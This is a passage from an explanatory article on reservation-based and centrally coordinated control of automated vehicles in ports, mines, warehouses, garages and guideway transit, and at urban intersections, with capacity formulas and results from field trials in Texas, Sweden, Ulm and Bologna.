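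The alternative is to reserve the whole journey before the vehicle sets off. *Conflict-free Real-time AGV Routing*, by Möhring, Köhler and colleagues, describes a program that searches for the shortest path through free time windows. Suppose an AGV could reach a crossing in 20 seconds and needs 5 seconds to cross. The crossing is free until second 15 and again from second 24 to second 60. The AGV can wait on the lane before the crossing until second 24, provided that no other vehicle has reserved that lane for that time. Otherwise the program looks for another route. Once it has found a route, it updates the free windows for the next vehicle.

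*Dynamic Routing of Automated Guided Vehicles in Real-time* (Gawrilow, Köhler and colleagues, 2007) evaluates an algorithm for the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg. The terminal's operator reports in HHLA's *A career review of AGVs* that transponders in the floor help its control system find and improve routes in real time.

Real vehicles don't keep exactly to their time windows. Maza and Castagna showed in 2005 that this needn't cause a deadlock, as long as vehicles pass each point in the planned order. If one is late, the next waits for it. A late AGV can therefore keep its place in the order, even if that delays others, whereas Dresner and Stone's cars have to cancel a reservation they can't meet.

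Such control is easier to accept in a port than on a public road. Delays in a port hold up containers rather than people, and the operator can postpone a vehicle's departure or give it a different job. The operator of a public intersection can't control when people leave home. Public intersections also have crosswalks, and drivers there don't all work for the same company.

Tuas had handled 10 million containers by early 2025, most of them carried by AGVs. That is good evidence that central control can run a large fleet for years, but it doesn't show how much the crossing rules reduce delay.

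Ports are also moving away from complete separation. HHLA counts around 15 container terminals that use AGVs, all on newly built sites. For later phases at Tuas, the ministry describes vehicles that navigate with their own sensors and can share space with human-driven ones. Nooyens (2024) sees the same advantage in autonomous terminal tractors, which can work alongside human-driven trucks in existing terminals. So even an operator with full control of its site may prefer automated vehicles that don't need every vehicle to take part.

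### Open-pit mines

Mining companies run driverless haul trucks that weigh hundreds of tonnes and can travel at up to about 60 km/h. A central system reserves a stretch of road ahead for each truck and doesn't let these stretches overlap. At a junction, the second truck waits until the first has cleared the shared part. The trucks also have obstacle sensors, and they stop if they lose contact with the control system.

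Rio Tinto had about 80 such trucks in Western Australia's Pilbara region at the end of 2017. The company reported that each had worked about 700 hours more that year than a conventional truck, at about 15% lower cost. Much of that gain comes from trucks not stopping for breaks or shift changes, so it is weak evidence about junctions.

Mines still have some human drivers, since supervisors, maintenance crews and water carts use the same roads. But the company can require every vehicle to carry a radio and positioning equipment, and can train every driver, neither of which a city can easily do.

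Even those rules can fail. In August 2014, a driverless haul truck and a human-driven water cart collided at an intersection in a Western Australian mine. The truck was turning along its assigned route, but the water cart's driver didn't know it was about to turn. A timetable that includes every vehicle can still be unsafe if the people on the road don't know what is in it.

### Warehouses and deadlock

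Amazon said in July 2025 that it had a million robots at more than 300 sites. Many of them carry shelves or packages across a fenced floor divided into a grid. The original shelf-carrying robots moved at about 1.3 metres per second, roughly walking pace. In a typical system of this kind, software reserves squares of the grid along a robot's path, much as Dresner and Stone's manager reserves tiles. Workers who have to enter the floor also communicate with the robots, through a vest that signals their presence.

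Amazon also said that a new AI planner would cut its robots' travel time by 10%. The comparison is with its earlier planning software, so the 10% doesn't measure the benefit of central control itself.

Preventing collisions on such floors is easier than keeping everything moving. Suppose four one-way lanes form a square, each lane is full, and the first vehicle in each wants to turn into the next lane. None of them can move until another does. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) describes how to detect such jams by recording which vehicle is waiting for which and searching for a loop. The method also looks for vehicles stuck waiting for one in the loop.

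*OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) prevents the loop from forming. A planner proposes routes and an order of crossing, and a separate guard blocks any move that would complete a ring of full lanes. In tests on eight floor layouts, three planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs when vehicles had to keep strictly to the planned order, and in none with the guard. The guard also works if the planner sends bad proposals or fails entirely.

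The guarantee limits how much traffic a floor can carry. If vehicles may never get stuck inside a crossing, even when others stop without warning, the flow on a stretch of lane can't exceed

$$\frac{B}{T_s}$$

where *B* is the number of vehicles that fit on it and *T*ₛ the time it takes to drive along it. A short lane with room for two vehicles and a travel time of 10 seconds can carry at most 720 vehicles an hour.

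City blocks are longer and cars drive faster on them, so this limit would rarely matter there. A 70-metre lane holds about ten cars, and a car travels its length in 5 seconds at 50 km/h. By the same formula, the lane could carry two cars a second, nearly four times the flow that human drivers achieve. A city intersection manager could therefore refuse entry to cars that have no room to leave the intersection, as Dresner's thesis proposes, without losing much capacity in free-flowing traffic.

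One-way lanes are another way to prevent vehicles from blocking each other, but they lengthen trips. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes experiments from 2020 in which warehouses with one-way aisles did worse than those with two-way aisles and software to avoid or resolve deadlocks, although no single strategy was best everywhere.

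### Parking garages and pods

In an automated valet garage, the driver gets out at the entrance and the car parks itself. In 2022, German regulators approved a system by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz at Stuttgart Airport for use without a driver on board. Sensors in the garage monitor the route, and the garage's computer sends the car driving commands. If something is in the way, the car stops and waits until the route is clear.

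Dresner and Stone rejected this kind of remote control for intersections. It is more practical in a garage, where cars move at about walking pace and can stop within a metre. The operator can also use the entrance barrier to keep out cars that lack the equipment. But a garage with a few cars moving at once doesn't need an efficient crossing order, so success there wouldn't show that the control could work at a busy intersection.

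A robotaxi depot would be a better test, because one company owns all the cars and many of them move at the same time. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars woke people living near a San Francisco parking lot by honking at each other at night. Waymo had added a feature that made its cars honk when another car came too close at low speed. Software that assigned each car in the lot a path and a time could have prevented many of these encounters, and Waymo could have used it without an agreement with a city or another carmaker.

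Personal rapid transit comes closer to the reservation idea. Small automated vehicles run on their own guideway and take passengers directly to their destination. Heathrow Airport opened a line in 2011 with 21 pods that travel at up to 40 km/h. A larger system in Morgantown, West Virginia, has carried passengers since 1975 and has about 70 vehicles, which travel at up to 30 mph (48 km/h).

Morgantown's control system assigns vehicles to imaginary slots that move along the guideway 15 seconds apart. A vehicle leaves a station only when it has a slot that will also be free where its route merges with another. A separate safety system stops vehicles that get too close. Slots 15 seconds apart allow 240 vehicles an hour, less than a third of what one lane can carry at the fixed-time light in the earlier example. But each vehicle holds about 20 people, so the guideway can still move several thousand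 people an hour.

The passengers wait at the station instead of at the merge. Suppose a share *ρ* of the slots is already taken at each of *m* merges, at random. If slots are *h* seconds apart, the average extra wait for one that is free all the way is

$$h\left(\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^m} - 1\right)$$

With half the slots taken, the average wait is 15 seconds for a trip with one merge and 105 seconds for a trip with three. Reserving a whole trip gets harder with every merge, and a drive across a city may include dozens of intersections. A guideway also has no crosswalks, and Morgantown's vehicles merge but don't cross each other's paths as cars do at a four-way intersection.

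### Would lanes or zones for CAVs help?

A lane reserved for CAVs lets them follow each other closely, but it leaves less space for other vehicles. Suppose a road has three lanes in each direction, and CAVs may use any of them. CAVs keep a headway of 1 second behind another CAV, and all other headways are 1.9 seconds. If the vehicles mix at random, the average headway at a CAV share *p* is 1.9 − 0.9*p*² seconds. The table compares two layouts, one with three ordinary lanes and one with two ordinary lanes and a lane for CAVs only.

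| CAV share of traffic | Three ordinary lanes (vehicles per hour) | One lane reserved (vehicles per hour) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 4,210 | −26% |
| 30% | 5,940 | 5,410 | −9% |
| 50% | 6,450 | 7,390 | +15% |
| 70% | 7,400 | 7,770 | +5% |
| 90% | 9,220 | 9,270 | Less than +1% |

The reserved lane becomes beneficial once connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) make up about 38% of traffic. Lanhang Ye and Toshiyuki Yamamoto found a similar pattern in simulations published in 2018. A reserved lane reduced total throughput when CAVs were rare, and its advantage shrank when they made up most of the traffic.

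Cars in a reserved lane still have to cross the paths of human drivers at the next intersection, so the lane needs a blue phase, a bridge or an ordinary light there.

Reserving a whole zone for automated vehicles would remove human drivers from the intersections inside it. In 2017, Zhibin Chen, Fang He and colleagues proposed a method for choosing the best location for such a zone. In their model, human drivers have to go around the zone. A central system picks the routes of automated vehicles inside it, and the vehicles choose their own routes outside it.

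Whether that saves time overall depends on how long the detour is. If each CAV saves *s* seconds by crossing the zone and each human driver loses *d* seconds by avoiding it, total travel time falls only when

$$p > \frac{d}{s + d}$$

Suppose a CAV saves 10 seconds at each of six intersections and the detour takes three minutes. Then CAVs have to make up at least 75% of the traffic. If the detour takes only 30 seconds, a third is enough. These figures leave out congestion on the roads around the zone, which would raise the threshold.

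The formula also leaves out people who need to get to an address inside the zone. A resident with an old car could no longer drive home, and a plumber with an old van could no longer drive to jobs there. People could still walk in, so the zone would need crossings that stop the cars. A business park with its own shuttles and a car park at the edge would exclude fewer people than an ordinary neighbourhood.

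### Converting one intersection

A city could convert a single intersection instead, but it would still have to keep human drivers out. That limits the choice to places such as a crossing of two roads that only automated trucks or buses use. Converting one intersection may also bring little benefit, since chains of neighbouring intersections did better in Patel's simulations of Austin.

Researchers at Ulm University and Bosch have developed a method that excludes nobody. The intersection has no traffic lights, and human drivers follow the normal priority rules. When two or more CAVs approach, a computer may ask one with priority to let another go first. Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, extended the method to roundabouts and narrow roads. It works like this:

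1. Roadside sensors track every vehicle within an area about 100 metres across. The CAVs also send their routes.
2. Five times a second, the computer considers up to 100 ways of changing which CAV goes first. It assumes that each human driver will take whichever route conflicts most with the others.
3. It predicts the next 12 seconds of traffic for each option and picks the one that loses the least time.
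4. It sends each affected CAV the earliest time it may enter the shared space or the latest time it must leave.
5. If any CAV refuses, the computer cancels the plan for all of them and starts again.

The measure of lost time is

$$L = \sum_i w_i \int \left(1 - \frac{v_i(t)}{v_{\max,i}(t)}\right) dt$$

where *v*ᵢ is the speed of vehicle *i*, *v*ₘₐₓ the speed limit where it is, and *w*ᵢ its weight. With a weight of 1, a car that drives at half the speed limit for 10 seconds loses 5 seconds. The sum includes human drivers, so a plan that helps two CAVs but holds up a queue of other cars scores badly.

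In simulations of 13 real locations, Mertens and Buchholz found clear gains once 40% of vehicles cooperated. The share has to be that high partly because the computer needs at least two CAVs to coordinate. If five vehicles are near the intersection, the chance that at least two are CAVs is 66% at a share of 40%, but 8% at 10%. At 1.6%, the upper estimate for robotaxis in San Francisco's traffic, it is about one in 400. The CAVs' paths also have to conflict, and human drivers mustn't be in the way.

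When few vehicles take part, the system would rarely do anything, but it wouldn't make anyone wait at an extra red light. The main cost would be the sensors.

### What has run on real vehicles?

Field trials have typically involved two or three vehicles in a single crossing, according to *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, which reports a demonstration in Bologna in June 2026. *Bringing Simulation to Life* (Quinlan, Au and colleagues, 2010) tested Dresner and Stone's protocol on a full-size car in Texas. *Optimal Coordination of Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Hult, Zanon and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on the AstaZero test track in Sweden. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) tested the Ulm method on a public road.

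| Test | Automated vehicles | Speed | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | Up to 27 km/h | All the other traffic was simulated |
| Sweden | 3 | Up to 50 km/h on crossing paths, 90 km/h side by side | Closed track, drivers on board, extra space around the crossing |
| Ulm | 3, among ordinary traffic | About 27 km/h on average | Safety drivers, and each car checked its own plan |
| Bologna | 4 model cars | Up to 3.6 km/h | All cars stopped if one had a problem |

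The Texas car, called Marvin, drove through a real intersection while an onboard computer simulated more than 100 other vehicles. The manager treated Marvin as one more car in the simulation. This let the researchers find out, without risking a crash, how accurately a real car keeps a reservation.

Marvin was much less accurate than the simulated cars, so it needed larger buffers. Its static buffer was 1 metre, compared with the simulator's default of 0.25 metres. It also needed a time buffer of 2 seconds, where the default was none, and 4 seconds at the exits instead of half a second. At Marvin's top speed of 7.5 metres per second, a 4-metre car occupies a 3.5-metre tile for 1 second. With 2 seconds added before and after, the manager has to reserve the tile for 5 seconds.

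Quinlan and colleagues then simulated an intersection where every car had Marvin's limits. It became congested at about 200 cars an hour in each lane, a quarter of what a lane can carry at the fixed-time light in the earlier example. Reservations still caused less delay than traffic lights or stop signs in a comparison that covered traffic only up to about 140 cars an hour per lane. This result supports using reservations at quiet intersections, at least with cars as imprecise as Marvin.

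Marvin's slow acceleration was part of the problem. For safety and comfort, it rarely exceeded 0.5 metres per second squared, compared with 4 in the default settings. From a standstill, a car needs 9.2 seconds to travel 21 metres at the lower rate and 3.2 at the higher one. Quinlan and colleagues also found that simulated cars often held a reservation and then cancelled it because they couldn't arrive as planned. They fixed this by having the car work out a full schedule of speeds before it makes a request. The schedule gives priority to the highest possible speed at the entrance, and then to the earliest arrival.

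The Swedish cars were far more precise. Hult and colleagues ran 75 tests in which three Volvos would have collided without intervention. A coordinator assigned each car a time slot for the intersection, and the car adjusted its acceleration ten times a second to keep to it. For the fastest runs, the cars drove side by side on a straight road and treated a marked stretch of it as the intersection, so a mistake couldn't cause a crash.

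The researchers checked each car's position against its slot when it entered and when it left. Of 450 checks, 255 were within the limits, 181 were off by less than 1 metre and 14 by more. They attribute the 14 failures to impossible starting positions, large disturbances close to the intersection and settings they were still adjusting. In the successful runs they plotted, an extra margin of 0.7 metres on each side would have kept the cars completely apart.

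That is a small margin, but the cars had satellite positioning accurate to centimetres when it worked. In one Volvo, a software fault threw the position off by metres about once a second. Another couldn't accelerate as hard as its controller assumed. A manager that accepts cars from many makers would have to handle such faults without advance warning.

The system was also slow to react. In one run, the driver of the first car braked for 2 seconds, starting 1.8 seconds into the test. The new slots took effect only after 6 seconds, because the coordinator updated them every 3 seconds using information that was one round old. Hult and colleagues say that most of the delay was idle time they could remove. All the tests used a fixed crossing order and at most three cars, so they don't show how the system handles a steady stream of traffic.

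The Ulm trial is the most relevant to public roads. Klimke and colleagues had three CAVs approach a small suburban intersection from different directions. The car on the main road had priority, so the other two would normally have waited. The researchers drove the scenario 5 times under the normal rules and 32 times with a planner coordinating the cars. When the main-road car gave way, the other two crossed at the same time and saved about 7 seconds each. The main-road car rarely lost more than 2 seconds.

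That saves about 12 seconds for three cars, but the researchers had arranged the encounter, so the trial does not show how often three CAVs would meet in this way. In simulations with 50% CAVs, the planners found a useful change of order in about a third of cases.

Simulations by Klimke and colleagues also give reason for caution about safety. With only CAVs on the road, the more efficient of the two planners left less than a second between conflicting cars in 35% of cases. The other planner, which had learned by trial and error, did so in 7%, compared with 4% when the cars followed the priority rules. The team didn't calculate these measures for the road tests because the cars' controllers weren't fully tuned. Neither planner accounted for pedestrians or cyclists.

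The Bologna cars ran for much longer. Four model cars, each half a metre long, drove around a figure-eight track without a collision until their batteries ran out after more than an hour. At the crossing, two went straight, one turned left and one turned right.

The small scale makes the task easier than it looks, because a model car can stop in fewer of its own lengths than a full-size car. At 1 metre per second, a model car covers two of its own lengths each second, as does a 5-metre car at 36 km/h. If both brake at 3 metres per second squared, the model stops within a third of its length, while the full-size car needs more than three lengths.

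The Bologna design calls for cars to go back to normal right-of-way rules when coordination fails. The demonstration used a simpler backup: all the cars stopped. This happened rarely, usually because one car had a flat battery. A warehouse could use the same backup and send someone to fetch the failed robot, but on a public street the stopped cars would block everyone behind them.
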